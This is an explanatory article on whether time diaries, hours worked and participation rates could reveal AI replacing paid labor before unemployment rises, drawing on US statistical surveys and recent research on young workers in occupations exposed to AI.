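# Time-use surveys, hours worked and participation rates as early signs of AI replacing labor

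## Why might hours or participation change before unemployment does?

The best-known measure of how much people work is the unemployment rate, the share of the labor force that has no job and is looking for one. Statistical agencies also publish the labor force participation rate, which is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and data on weekly hours worked. Many countries run time-use surveys, in which respondents account for a whole day, activity by activity. As artificial intelligence (AI) takes on tasks that people used to do for pay, economists have begun to ask which of these measures would change first.

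Labor substitution means that AI does work people used to do for pay, so the same output takes fewer paid human hours. Displacement, which may follow, means that a worker loses a job or occupation, or fails to get into one. Much substitution could happen without moving the unemployment rate, which counts only people who have no work and are looking for it. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, notes that the rate leaves out people who have stopped looking and people with less work than they want. A government that waits for unemployment to rise before planning benefits or retraining may therefore start late.

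In November 2026, US unemployment fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent even though employers cut a net 6,000 jobs. Analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the fall in unemployment to the labor force, which shrank by about 178,000 people. That is roughly 0.1 percent of the labor force, so if they had all kept looking for work, the rate would have stayed about the same. Nobody has shown that AI played a role, and a change this small may be noise. Economists also disagreed about whether the news was bad. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought the report was very strong because most people who want to work already have jobs.

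### Who counts as unemployed

The American rates come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. It covers people aged 16 and over, apart from active-duty members of the armed forces and people in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* sorts them into three groups:

- Employed people did at least one hour of paid work in the survey's reference week, or at least 15 hours of unpaid work in a family business, or had a job from which they were temporarily away.
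- Unemployed people had no job that week, were available for one, and had made at least one active effort to find one in the previous four weeks. People on temporary layoff who expect a recall count as unemployed even if they are not searching.
- Everyone else is outside the labor force.

The labor force is the employed plus the unemployed, and the headline ratios follow from that:

- participation rate = labor force ÷ population
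- unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ labor force
- employment-population ratio = employed ÷ population

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put the population at 275.7 million in October 2026 and the labor force at 170.7 million, of whom 163.6 million had jobs and 7.1 million were unemployed. The participation rate was 61.9 percent, the unemployment rate 4.1 percent and the employment-population ratio 59.3 percent.

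One hour of work is enough to be classed as employed, so a freelance illustrator whose commissions drop from forty hours a week to four still counts. The rule on searching for work is much stricter. Sending a résumé or asking a friend for leads qualifies, but taking a training course or reading job advertisements without answering them does not. A bookkeeper who loses her job and retrains for six months without applying for anything is not counted as unemployed after the first few weeks.

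The Bureau also publishes broader rates. U-4 adds discouraged workers, who want a job but have stopped looking because they think there is none for them. U-5 adds everyone else who wants a job, could take one and has looked in the past year but not in the past four weeks. U-6 adds people who are working part time because they cannot get more hours. On the October figures, these rates come to about 4.4, 5.1 and 7.9 percent, against the official 4.1. But of the roughly 6.0 million people outside the labor force who said they wanted a job, only 1.6 million met the conditions for U-5 and U-6. U-6 also counts a shorter week only if it falls below 35 hours and the worker gives an economic reason, such as slack business, so it misses a cut from 44 hours to 39.

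### The arithmetic of total hours

Total labor hours, as IZA World of Labor's *The importance and challenges of measuring work hours* sets them out, equal average weekly hours times employment times the number of weeks. For a single week the last term drops out, and employment splits into three parts:

total hours = population × participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate) × hours per worker

Total weekly hours worked equal the population times the participation rate, times one minus the unemployment rate, times the average workweek. This is true by definition. The participation rate is the labor force divided by the population, and one minus the unemployment rate is the share of the labor force that is employed, so multiplying the two gives the employment-population ratio. The formula doesn't show why any of these change, but it limits how they can change together. If total hours fall while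 the population stays the same, then participation must fall, unemployment must rise, the average workweek must shorten, or some combination of these must happen.

Suppose that in a group of 100 adults, 60 work 38 hours a week each, or 2,280 hours in all, and 2.5 are looking for work. The labor force is 62.5, so unemployment is 4 percent. Total hours then fall by 10 percent, to 2,052.

| What happens | Labor force | Employed | Hours per worker | Participation rate | Unemployment rate |
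|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 62.5 | 60 | 38 | 62.5% | 4.0% |
| Everyone works a shorter week | 62.5 | 60 | 34.2 | 62.5% | 4.0% |
| Six workers leave the labor force | 56.5 | 54 | 38 | 56.5% | 4.4% |
| Six workers lose their jobs and look for new ones | 62.5 | 54 | 38 | 62.5% | 13.6% |

The paid work lost is the same in the last three rows. In the third row, the unemployment rate rises slightly only because the same 2.5 job seekers are now part of a smaller labor force. The employment-population ratio is a better measure here, since it falls from 60 to 54 percent whether or not the six people who lost jobs look for new ones, but it also doesn't change when everyone works a shorter week instead.

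A real effect would probably be much smaller and spread across all the terms. Starting from the same 100 adults, a 1 percent fall in total hours could come from a cut of 23 minutes in every worker's week, a fall of 0.6 points in participation, or a rise of about one point in unemployment. Most people would notice the rise in unemployment in the news, but hardly anyone would notice the shorter workweek.

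Falling participation has recently done much to hold down the US unemployment rate. PIMCO's *As older workers retire, labor costs ease* calculates that unemployment would have been roughly 5.6 percent in July 2026, 1.5 points above the actual rate, if the labor force had grown in line with the population. This surely overstates the effect, because it assumes that everyone missing from the labor force would be looking for work and not finding it. PIMCO, an investment firm, also connects the drop in participation with retirement, not AI. Slow population growth can hold down unemployment too. Job growth averaged only 47,000 a month in the three months to November, but the economist Dean Baker told Xinhua, in *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), that with net immigration near zero this is enough, by most estimates, to keep unemployment from rising. Hiring that would have been a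 sign of trouble a few years ago may therefore no longer be one.

### The routes substitution can take

Suppose an accounting firm has ten accountants who each work 40 hours a week, and AI can now do 40 of those 400 hours of work.

At first, the accountants may finish their work early and spend the rest of the week on what economists call on-the-job leisure, which is time at the workplace or on the clock but not working. The firm still pays for 400 hours. The Current Employment Statistics (CES), the monthly American survey of employers, collects hours paid, so its average workweek would not change, and neither would employment or participation. Only a record of what people do during the day could show the change, which is one reason to look at time diaries.

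A firm that needs less labor could shorten the week by cutting overtime or moving everyone to 36 hours. Employers can change hours more easily than headcount, and IZA World of Labor notes that in past recessions they cut hours before they laid people off. Changes in hours per worker can be large compared with changes in the number of people employed. *Where Are the Workers?* (2024) estimates that counting only employment and participation would miss more than half of the fall in US labor supply between 2019 and 2022. That fall came during the pandemic and not from automation, so it shows how large a drop in hours those measures can miss, but not whether AI will cause one.

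If an accountant retires and the firm does not replace him, nobody has lost a job. The effect on the statistics depends on what the graduate who would have been hired does instead. If she applies elsewhere, she is counted as unemployed. If she stays at university, she is counted as outside the labor force, and if she finds work in a shop, she is counted as employed. Weekly claims for unemployment benefits are very timely, but they would probably miss her in all three cases because, as Beech points out, job seekers without recent employment often do not qualify.

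This route has the most evidence behind it so far. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed millions of American workers through ADP payroll records up to June 2026. They found no economy-wide displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI (those in which AI could do, or already does, much of the work), employment was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. An analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found a similar but milder pattern in the CPS, and layoffs did not explain it. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, likewise report that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring instead of rising unemployment.

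Slower hiring can also raise unemployment, however. Kaymak (2026) finds in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* that since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations with greater exposure to AI, especially among the young. People in those occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not losing jobs any faster. So unemployment will not necessarily be the last measure to change, because a hiring freeze raises it as soon as enough of the people who can't find work keep looking.

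Workers can also leave the labor force. A 61-year-old accountant who sees little future in the work might retire early, and others might go back to school or stay home with a child. Participation then falls while unemployment barely changes. Rising participation can have the opposite effect, raising the unemployment rate even as a larger share of people have jobs, so either measure alone can mislead. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* attributes nearly half of the rise in young workers' unemployment rate in its district, which covers part of the Midwest and South, to AI job demand. Yet the share of those young people with jobs also rose, because participation had risen.

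When people think of AI replacing labor, they usually think of layoffs, which are also the route most likely to raise the unemployment rate. But even layoffs may raise it only briefly, because a laid-off worker who picks up two hours of paid work a week counts as employed, and one who stops searching no longer counts as unemployed after four weeks.

### When AI raises the demand for a worker's time

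AI can also complement a worker, making the worker's time more valuable and increasing demand for it. Suppose AI lets a translator finish in 36 hours a week's work that used to take 40. If clients want the same amount of translation, four hours of paid work disappear. If lower prices lead them to order 5 percent more, the translator works 37.8 hours, and if they order 20 percent more, the week grows to 43.2 hours. Hours stay at 40 if orders rise by about 11 percent. Data on hours show only the net result, so a flat workweek could mean either that AI had no effect or that it saved a lot of time, which extra demand then filled.

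AI can also replace some workers in an occupation while helping others. An earlier version of the payroll study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), used records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to estimate whether AI mostly automates an occupation's tasks or mostly assists the person doing them. Young workers' employment fell in the occupations where AI mostly automates and grew in those where it mostly assists. According to the Dallas Fed, wages have not fallen in the sectors most exposed to AI, even though employment of under-25s has. If AI were replacing everybody in these sectors, one would expect pay to weaken. Fewer beginners and steady pay fit better with AI that replaces novices' work and supports experienced staff. However, average pay could also hold steady because beginners earn less, so having fewer of them raises the average.

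### Four tests for an early warning

Data on hours, participation or time use can give early warning that AI is replacing labor only if they change before the unemployment rate does, are sensitive enough to detect an effect of plausible size, rarely give false alarms, and make it possible to trace the change to AI.

An indicator gives early warning only if its figures come out before the unemployment figures show the change. A yearly survey that picks up a change six months before the unemployment rate shows it is no use as a warning if the survey's results appear a year later.

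A survey's ability to detect an effect depends on its sample size and on which workers are affected. In the CPS, employment has to change by about 650,000 in a month before the Bureau of Labor Statistics considers the change statistically significant; in the much larger CES, the threshold is about 122,000. An effect on a small group easily disappears in a national average. Among young workers, the share of employment in the most exposed occupations fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 15.5 percent in September 2025, according to the Dallas Fed. Workers aged 20 to 24 are only about 9 percent of the labor force, so a drop of 0.9 points among them comes to less than a tenth of a point for the country. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* acknowledges that its economy-wide method has the same limit. The method would clearly detect a very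 large effect but could miss a small one, which is what an early warning needs to catch.

A fall in participation can be a false alarm. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation — August 2026* (2026) put the participation rate at 61.6 percent, down half a point since January, which could have looked like people giving up on work. By October the rate was back at 61.9 percent, and the Bureau described it as little changed since January. Hours can also give false alarms. A badly timed snowstorm is more likely to shorten the average workweek than to cut employment, since anyone paid for even part of the pay period stays on the payroll count.

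Tracing a change to AI may be the hardest test. The usual method compares workers in more and less exposed occupations, and studies using it sometimes disagree. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, finds that unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 for the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points for the least exposed fifth, which looks like a general softening of the labor market. Kaymak finds a larger rise among more exposed workers. Age may explain part of the difference, since Kaymak's gap is widest among young workers and a comparison across all ages would dilute it. The official data are also poorly suited to settling the question. The CES has the larger sample but does not record workers' occupations or ages. The CPS records both, but its sample of 60,000 households includes few people in narrow groups such as 23-year-old programmers.

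## What do time-use surveys record about work?

Time-use surveys could record the on-the-job leisure that the monthly labor statistics miss, because respondents list everything they did over 24 hours, in order, with the length of each activity. Governments collect these lists, called time diaries, largely to measure unpaid work such as childcare and cooking, but they cover paid work too.

The United States has run the American Time Use Survey (ATUS) since 2003. According to *Increasing the Usability of the American Time Use Survey* (2025), it is the only nationally representative diary survey in the world that collects data every year. That makes it the best candidate for detecting a change as recent as AI. Whether it can do so depends on how interviewers record a respondent's day and how coders classify the activities in it.

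### From a phone call to a six-digit code

The American Time Use Survey (ATUS) draws its sample from households that have finished their eighth and last interview for the Current Population Survey (CPS). The Census Bureau, which runs the ATUS for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, selects about 2,050 of these households a month and picks one person aged 15 or over from each at random. Only that person can answer the ATUS, whereas in the CPS one member of a household may answer for the others.

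The American Time Use Survey assigns each respondent one day of the week to report on. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Supporting Statement for American Time Use Survey* allocates 10 percent of the sample to each weekday and 25 percent each to Saturday and Sunday. If a respondent's day is Tuesday, an interviewer phones her on a Wednesday and asks about the day before. If she doesn't pick up, the interviewer tries again on later Wednesdays, for up to eight weeks. In a 2001 trial, letting people switch to another day raised the response rate by about four percentage points, but the Bureau rejected the change because it produced too many interviews on Wednesdays and too few on Fridays.

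The call takes about 20 minutes. It begins with questions about her job and her usual weekly hours, and then the diary starts. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Questionnaire* (2021), the interviewer first asks what she was doing at 4 a.m. yesterday, and then keeps asking what she did next until they reach 4 a.m. on the day of the call. For most activities the interviewer also asks where she was and who was with her. An average diary has 19 activities. Hers might look like this:

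| Time | What she reports | Where | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:00–7:00 | Sleeping | – | 010101 |
| 7:00–7:45 | Washing and dressing | – | 010201 |
| 7:45–8:30 | Driving to work | Car | 180501 |
| 8:30–10:30 | Working | Workplace | 050101 |
| 10:30–10:45 | Drinking coffee | Workplace | 110101 |
| 10:45–12:30 | Working | Workplace | 050101 |
| 12:30–1:00 | Eating lunch | Workplace | 110101 |
| 1:00–5:00 | Working | Workplace | 050101 |
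| 5:00–5:45 | Driving home | Car | 180501 |
| 5:45–7:00 | Cooking dinner | Home | 020201 |
| 7:00–8:00 | Eating dinner | Home | 110101 |
| 8:00–8:40 | Answering e-mail | Home | 050101 |
| 8:40–9:10 | Reading job ads online | Home | 050401 |
| 9:10–10:30 | Playing cards | Home | 120307 |
| 10:30–4:00 | Sleeping | – | 010101 |

Before hanging up, the interviewer asks whether any of the respondent's other activities were part of her job, and then whether anyone paid her, or will pay her, for anything else she did, not counting paid breaks. An evening e-mail, for example, is coded as work if she says in answer to the first question that it was for her job.

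Census Bureau staff then assign the codes, but interviewers never code their own interviews. The first two digits give one of 17 major categories, the next two a narrower group and the last two a specific activity. In 050101, the 05 stands for work and work-related activities, the first 01 for working and the second 01 for the main job. Each activity has its own record in the public data, with start and stop times, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey (ATUS) Data Dictionary* (2026) illustrates.

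By this account, the analyst worked 8 hours and 25 minutes on Tuesday, including 40 minutes at home. She was at the workplace for 8 hours and 30 minutes and spent 45 minutes of that time on coffee and lunch.

### From diaries to national averages

The Bureau publishes three main figures for each activity. Write T for the hours that a respondent spent on the activity, I for an indicator that equals 1 if she did it at all that day and 0 if she did not, and w for her weight, which is the number of person-days that her diary represents. Summing over all respondents:

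- average hours per day = Σ(w × T) ÷ Σw
- share participating = Σ(w × I) ÷ Σw
- average hours of those who took part = Σ(w × I × T) ÷ Σ(w × I)

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) reports that in 2025, people aged 15 and over worked an average of 3.03 hours a day. On an average day, 39.6 percent of them worked, for an average of 7.65 hours. Multiplying these two figures gives the overall average of 3.03 hours.

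The average of three hours a day is low because it includes retired people, students and everybody's days off. On an average day, 65.5 percent of employed people worked, and those who did averaged 7.66 hours. That comes to about five hours a day per employed person, or 35 hours a week.

People worked for 3.91 hours on an average weekday and 0.98 hours on an average weekend day or holiday. Half the diaries describe weekends, so a simple average of all diaries would put working time too low, at around 2.4 hours. The weights correct this by making each weekend diary count for less. They also adjust for a gap in the 2025 data. The federal government shutdown stopped interviews from October 1 to November 12, so there are no diaries for September 30 to November 11, and the remaining diaries from that quarter represent the missing weeks.

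The split between the share who work and the length of their day helps distinguish two possible effects of AI. The share who work on a given day, 39.6 percent, would fall if AI pushed people out of work altogether, and their average working time, 7.65 hours, would fall if AI shortened the working day. But these changes look small in the average for the whole population. If everyone who works on a given day stopped 15 minutes earlier, that average would fall by only six minutes, which would be hard to detect with the roughly 6,100 people interviewed in 2025.

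### Idle time at work

The diary records both what people do and where they do it, so researchers can measure how much time people spend at the workplace without working. *Not Working at Work* (Burda, Genadek and Hamermesh, 2016) does this with 35,548 ATUS diaries from 2003 to 2012. The sample includes only days on which the respondent spent some time at the workplace, and excludes the self-employed and people who gave no usual hours. The paper divides time at the workplace into working and everything else, such as eating, leisure, exercise and cleaning up.

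A typical day at the workplace lasted about eight hours and twenty minutes. Employees spent nearly 7 percent of it, or 34 minutes, not working on average, and roughly half of that time went to eating. Of these employees, 33.7 percent reported no time spent not working, not even for a meal. The rest averaged just over 50 minutes.

The estimate of 34 minutes is probably too low. Burda and colleagues point out that their measure leaves out meals eaten outside the workplace, which are common. A bigger problem is that, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey (ATUS) Coding Rules* (2025), interviewers should not collect the individual activities within the work day when respondents report going to work. A coffee break is recorded if the respondent mentions it as a separate activity, but ten minutes on a phone between tasks almost certainly isn't.

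The paper's main question was whether idle time changes with unemployment. Idle time could rise in a slump, because firms often keep staff they don't fully need (labor hoarding), or fall, because workers who fear for their jobs may try harder. Burda and colleagues compared states and months with different unemployment rates and found signs of both. When unemployment was higher, fewer workers reported any idle time, but those who did reported more of it.

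On balance, idle time rose slightly. Moving from the lowest state unemployment rate in the data (barely 2 percent) to the highest (over 14 percent) raised the idle share of the workday by 1.3 percentage points, or six to seven minutes. More than half of this effect remained after the researchers accounted for occupation, industry, state and month. But the effect depends heavily on the 1 percent of respondents who reported doing no work during their entire time at the workplace. Without them, the net effect was nearly zero, although the researchers warn that dropping people based on the outcome biases the result.

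If AI cuts the time an employee's task takes to a quarter, the employee has less to do, much like one whose firm has lost orders. This slack should raise idle time. But fear of displacement could make workers less willing to be idle, or to admit it, just as fewer of them reported idle time when unemployment was high. Idle time also moves with the business cycle, so a rise of a few minutes would not be enough to identify AI as the cause.

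### Work at home, on weekends and on the side

In 2025, 35 percent of employed people who worked on a given day did some of that work at home, for an average of 5.1 hours. Among workers aged 25 and over, the share was 51 percent for those with a bachelor's degree and 19 percent for those whose education ended with high school. On an average weekend day or holiday, 30 percent of employed people worked. College graduates were somewhat more likely than high school graduates to work on those days, but they averaged four hours, compared with 6.4 for high school graduates. The difference may arise because some people work a full shift, for example in a shop, while others catch up on tasks such as reports.

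Catching up is the kind of work that AI might remove first. A salaried analyst who no longer needs Sunday afternoon to finish her slides works several fewer hours. A diary for that Sunday would show the change, but the CES would not, because her paid hours stay the same.

Diaries also record small amounts of paid work that people may not think of as a job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *ATUS 2025 Lexicon* has separate codes for making crafts to sell, performing for pay, paid services such as babysitting and mowing lawns, and maintaining rental property. It codes driving for Uber or Lyft as ordinary work. A freelance illustrator who loses most of her commissions still counts as employed in the Current Population Survey, but diaries from illustrators like her would show far less work if the survey reached enough of them.

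### Looking for work, and where lost time goes

The diary counts more activities as job search than the unemployment rate does. It includes reading ads, checking vacancies and updating a résumé, whether or not the person already has a job. An employed analyst's half hour reading job ads is therefore recorded, and if many people in her occupation began doing the same, it could be an early sign that they were worried about their jobs. The diary also captures people who drop out of the unemployment count to retrain, because it records their classes under education.

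Alan Krueger and Andreas Mueller used the ATUS to measure how much time unemployed people spend looking for work. They found that unemployed Americans searched more than unemployed Europeans, and that people eligible for unemployment benefits searched more as their benefits were about to run out. A rise in search time could therefore come from a change in benefit rules rather than from a shortage of jobs caused by AI.

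Because every diary adds up to 24 hours, any fall in working time has to appear as a rise somewhere else. Mark Aguiar, Erik Hurst and Loukas Karabarbounis used this to trace the working time that Americans lost in the Great Recession. Much of it went into sleep and television, a good deal into unpaid work at home, and very little into looking for a job. If AI cuts working time, diaries could also show whether people are retraining, searching for work or watching more television.

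For this comparison, researchers would have to separate any effects of AI from other trends. People spent an average of 37 minutes a day on games and leisure computer use in 2025, up from 25 minutes in 2015, while socializing time fell from 41 minutes to 35. These averages are weak evidence about work because they cover the whole population, including retired people and teenagers.

### What the diaries leave out

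The American Time Use Survey has more than 400 activity codes, but they give very little detail about paid work. Softball and yoga each have their own code, while code 050101 covers reading and sending e-mail, writing memos, phoning clients, attending training, designing a website and browsing the internet for the job. The diary doesn't record which tasks an employee did or which tools she used, so two analysts can have identical records even if one wrote everything herself and the other had AI write it. In 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics asked to renew the survey for three more years with no changes to the interview.

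The Bureau sometimes adds questions for a year or two. One set, on paid leave and flexible schedules, ran in 2011, 2017–18 and 2024. The Bureau could add questions about AI in the same way, but the main diary will not provide that information.

Interviewers also record only one activity at a time. If a respondent reports two at once, the interviewer asks which was the main one and, if the respondent can't choose, records the one mentioned first. There are exceptions for looking after children under 13 and, since 2011, for care of older people. Extra questions on eating, asked alongside the diary in 2006 and 2007, give some idea of how much this leaves out. Burda and colleagues found that 41 percent of employees in their sample ate or drank while working in those years, and those who did spent almost two hours a day doing so.

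This limit is a serious problem for measuring AI's effect on work. A programmer who gives an AI agent a task and reads the news while it runs is doing two things at once. She would probably tell an interviewer that she was working, which is reasonable, since she has to be there when the agent finishes or gets stuck.

A third limit is that each person gives one interview about one day. The survey can show whether analysts as a group worked less in 2025 than in 2022, but not whether any particular analyst did. The group may also have changed in the meantime, for instance because firms hired fewer beginners. Researchers can link respondents to their earlier CPS interviews to find out whether they had a job a few months before. But the CPS has no diary, so researchers can't compare how the same person spent a day at two different times.

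### An analyst who finishes in one hour

Suppose the financial analyst used to spend four hours of an eight-hour day writing a report, and with AI it takes her one. Her firm hasn't changed her hours or salary. Her diary would depend on what she does with the other three hours and what she tells the interviewer.

| What she does with the three hours | What the diary records | Working time |
|---|---|---|
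| Writes three more reports | Working | 8 hours |
| Takes a course on new software for her job | Working | 8 hours |
| Drifts between her phone and her inbox, and says she worked all day | Working | 8 hours |
| Spends two hours on her phone, and says so | Working, then leisure at the workplace | 6 hours |
| Goes home three hours early | Working, then whatever she does at home | 5 hours |

The worker's diary is the same in the first and third rows. In the first, AI has made her more productive, and the firm gets four reports instead of one. In the third, the firm is paying for three hours it no longer needs, which might lead it to cut staff later. The diary records the change only if she leaves early or describes her idle time as something other than work.

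A worker who spends part of a slow afternoon on the phone has little reason to hide it from a Census Bureau interviewer, who doesn't work for her boss and tells her that her answers are confidential. She is more likely to leave it out because she doesn't think of it as a separate activity. Most people remember such an afternoon as being at the office until five, not as two hours of work, forty minutes on the phone and another twenty minutes of work.

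Suppose that AI frees three hours for 5 percent of the employees at work on a given day, and they spend all of that time idle. If they all reported this time in full, average idle time would rise by nine minutes, from 34 to 43. If they reported only a third of it, the rise would be three minutes, about half the difference in idle time that Burda and colleagues found between the lowest and highest unemployment rates in their data. A rise in recorded idle time would therefore probably understate the slack AI had created, and there could be slack even if recorded idle time stayed flat.

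Working from home may make some idle time easier to see in time-use diaries. An analyst who does laundry at two in the afternoon will probably record it, because it has a clear beginning and end. But the diary doesn't record which hours her employer pays for, so laundry during paid hours looks the same as laundry on an afternoon off. A measure that covers only the workplace, such as the one Burda and colleagues used, misses laundry done at home.

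### Time-use surveys in other countries

At least 32 other countries collect time-use data, but much less often than the United States, and many collect it in only part of the year. Japan runs its survey every five years. Its 2021 round came before ChatGPT, so the next one, due in 2026, will be the first that could show any effect of ChatGPT or later chatbots. South Korea also runs its survey every five years, and its last two rounds, in 2019 and 2024, came before and after ChatGPT's release. The pandemic also came between those rounds and changed where and how long people worked, so a simple comparison of the two can't isolate the effect of AI.

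Countries that follow the harmonised European guidelines run surveys about once a decade, most recently in a round planned for around 2020. The United Kingdom ran full national surveys in 2000–01 and 2014–15, and its statistics office has collected online diaries in separate waves since 2020. Long gaps do little harm to research on slow changes, such as how couples divide housework. But a country may have only one survey from before AI spread and one from well after, in which case researchers could not tell from them when working time began to change.

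## What do the monthly hours and participation figures measure?

The American time-diary survey publishes its results only once a year, so monthly figures on working time have to come from the CPS, which interviews households, or the CES, which collects payroll data from employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also combines the two to estimate the total hours that go into the country's output for its productivity statistics. The CES average workweek was 34.4 hours in October 2026, while IZA World of Labor puts the CPS average at around 39.

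Most of that gap arises because the surveys count different people and different things. These differences also affect what each survey could show if AI began to replace paid work.

### Three ways to count hours

CPS interviewers ask about one week a month, normally the week containing the 12th. According to *Is the workweek really overestimated?* (2014), by Bureau economists Frazis and Stewart, they first ask how many hours the person usually works, then whether she took time off or worked extra that week, and only then how many hours she actually worked. They ask about second jobs separately, but the Bureau publishes a single average of hours per employed person. The CPS covers nearly all civilian workers, including government staff, the self-employed and household workers such as nannies.

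Employers report to the CES the hours they paid for in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, which can last from a week to a month. The hours figures cover only private-sector employees outside farming. Someone with two employers is on two payrolls, so the CES counts her twice. If she works 25 hours in one job and 15 in the other, the CPS counts one person working 40 hours, while the CES counts two jobs averaging 20 hours.

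The productivity program calculates labor productivity as output divided by hours worked. Since 2022 it has estimated employees' hours worked by starting from the CES hours of all employees, subtracting paid leave using a survey of employee benefits, and adding unpaid extra hours using the CPS. It also adds the hours of the self-employed. It excludes government agencies and nonprofits because statisticians estimate their output from the wages they pay, so including them would make productivity growth look too low.

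| | CPS | CES | Productivity program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Households | Employers | CES, adjusted with other surveys |
| Self-employed people | Included | Left out if unincorporated | Included |
| Government staff | Included | Left out of hours | Mostly left out |
| Average is per | Person | Job | Job |
| Hours | Worked | Paid | Worked |
| Paid vacation | Left out | Included | Subtracted |
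| Unpaid overtime | Included | Left out | Added |

Suppose a publisher lays off its staff illustrator and hires her back as a freelancer for the same number of hours. The CES now counts one fewer job and none of her hours, although she works as much as before. The other two series should change little. If the publisher then uses AI for most of the illustrations and her week shrinks to ten hours, the CPS can record the lost hours but the CES can't, because she is no longer on a payroll.

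### Why a salaried week stays at forty hours

The Bureau of Labor Statistics instructs construction firms, on its CES reporting form, to report the hours of salaried and commission-only staff "based on their standard work week". The CES therefore misses the hours that salaried people work off the clock, as Eldridge, Pabilonia and Stewart (2021) point out. It also misses any reduction in those hours, which is a problem for studying AI because much of the work most exposed to it, such as accounting, financial analysis and software development, is salaried.

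Take an accountant with a salary for a standard week of 40 hours:

| Her week | CES | CPS |
|---|---|---|
| Works 50 hours in a busy period | 40 | 50 |
| Uses AI and works 42 hours | 40 | 42 |
| Uses AI, finishes in 30 hours and goes home | 40 | 30 |
| Uses AI, finishes in 30 hours and stays at her desk for 40 | 40 | Probably 40 |

AI has saved her 8 to 20 hours, but the CES figure is the same in every row. It would change only if the firm formally shortened her standard week or stopped employing her. The productivity series should reflect the drop from 50 hours to 42, because its estimate of unpaid extra hours comes from the CPS. None of the three series can identify the idle time in the last row.

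Employers have to record the hours of anyone they pay by the hour, so if a call center brings in a chatbot and cuts its agents' shifts from 38 hours to 34, the CES should show the cut within the month. A fall in CES hours would therefore be a better sign of AI replacing work in call centers than in accounting firms. Even among production and nonsupervisory workers, though, about 30 percent are salaried.

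Some evidence suggests that this rule hides real changes. IZA World of Labor describes a study that used CPS answers to imitate the CES treatment of salaried staff. The imitated series rose and fell less over the business cycle than hours worked, although both showed the same long-term trend. If paid hours understate the effect of a recession, they would probably also understate the effect of AI on salaried staff.

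### Why the two surveys tell different histories

Between 1964 and 2007, the CPS workweek in private nonfarm jobs hardly changed on balance. The CES workweek fell until the late 1980s, leveled off, and fell again after the late 1990s. An economist looking for signs that technology was shortening the week would have found them only in the CES series.

Frazis and Stewart (2010), in *Why Do BLS Hours Series Tell Different Stories About Trends in Hours*, used CPS answers to imitate the CES, adding one feature of the employer survey at a time. At the time, the main CES series covered only production and nonsupervisory workers, so they first dropped everyone else, who tend to work longer weeks. That lowered the CPS average by 1.3 to 1.7 hours. Counting jobs instead of people lowered it by about another 1.6 hours. Then they converted hours worked into hours paid by assuming that salaried people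 got paid for 40 hours, however long they had worked.

These steps lowered the estimates enough to explain most of the difference in level, but they explained none of the difference in trend. In 2007 the simulated CES series was still 1.6 hours above the actual one.

The CES average also depends on how often firms pay their staff. Suppose a full-time employee quits halfway through a two-week pay period and a replacement starts at once. The firm reports the usual 80 paid hours but two employees, so each appears to have worked 20 hours a week. Longer pay periods and more job changes both make the average workweek look shorter. Frazis and Stewart estimated that this accounted for about half an hour of the 1.6-hour gap in 2007, and at most 0.9 hours under extreme assumptions.

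Retail trade, leisure and hospitality, and professional and business services accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between the imitation and the real CES over the whole period. Frazis and Stewart could not say why. Professional and business services includes law, accounting and consulting firms, so AI is likely to matter a good deal in one of the industries where the surveys have disagreed most.

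The series differ less in their short-term changes. All of them tend to fall in recessions, and their trends have been similar since 2007. A slow decline in one series over several years would be weak evidence of labor substitution, because past declines in the CES have not been fully explained. A fall in both over a few months would be much harder to dismiss.

### Do people exaggerate their workweek?

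The CPS relies on people's own reports of their hours, and some researchers have argued that people overstate them. In *The overestimated workweek?* (1994), John Robinson and Ann Bostrom compared survey answers with time diaries and found that people overstated their workweek by about one hour in 1965 and about six hours in 1985. If they were right, hours worked could have fallen despite the flat CPS trend, and the CES would be closer to the truth.

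Frazis and Stewart reached a different conclusion in 2004 by comparing ATUS diaries with the same people's survey answers. They found that people overstated their usual hours but, on average, correctly reported how long they had worked in the previous week. Robinson and three colleagues replied in 2011 that all the survey questions produced overestimates of about the same size.

In their 2014 article, Frazis and Stewart checked the table behind that reply and found that it could not be right. In one comparison, men averaged 46.7 hours, women 43.9 and everybody together 43.5. No mixture of men and women can have an average below both. When they redid the analysis with data for 2003 to 2007, they got these results for people aged 18 to 64:

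| Question | Hours people reported | Hours in the diaries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual hours, asked in the ATUS | 41.2 | 37.5 | +3.7 |
| Usual hours, asked in the CPS | 40.4 | 38.4 | +2.0 |
| Last week's hours, CPS, compared with all diary days | 39.7 | 39.5 | +0.2 |
| Last week's hours, CPS, compared with diary days in the CPS survey week | 39.7 | 40.7 | −0.9 |

The hours people report therefore depend on how the question is worded. Asking for "usual" hours invites people to give their most common week and forget the weeks when they took a day off. The CPS's sequence of questions about time off and extra work seems to correct for this. Although the two economists work for the agency that publishes the CPS, anyone can repeat the arithmetic behind their criticism of the 2011 table. A separate British study also found that household survey answers were accurate on average.

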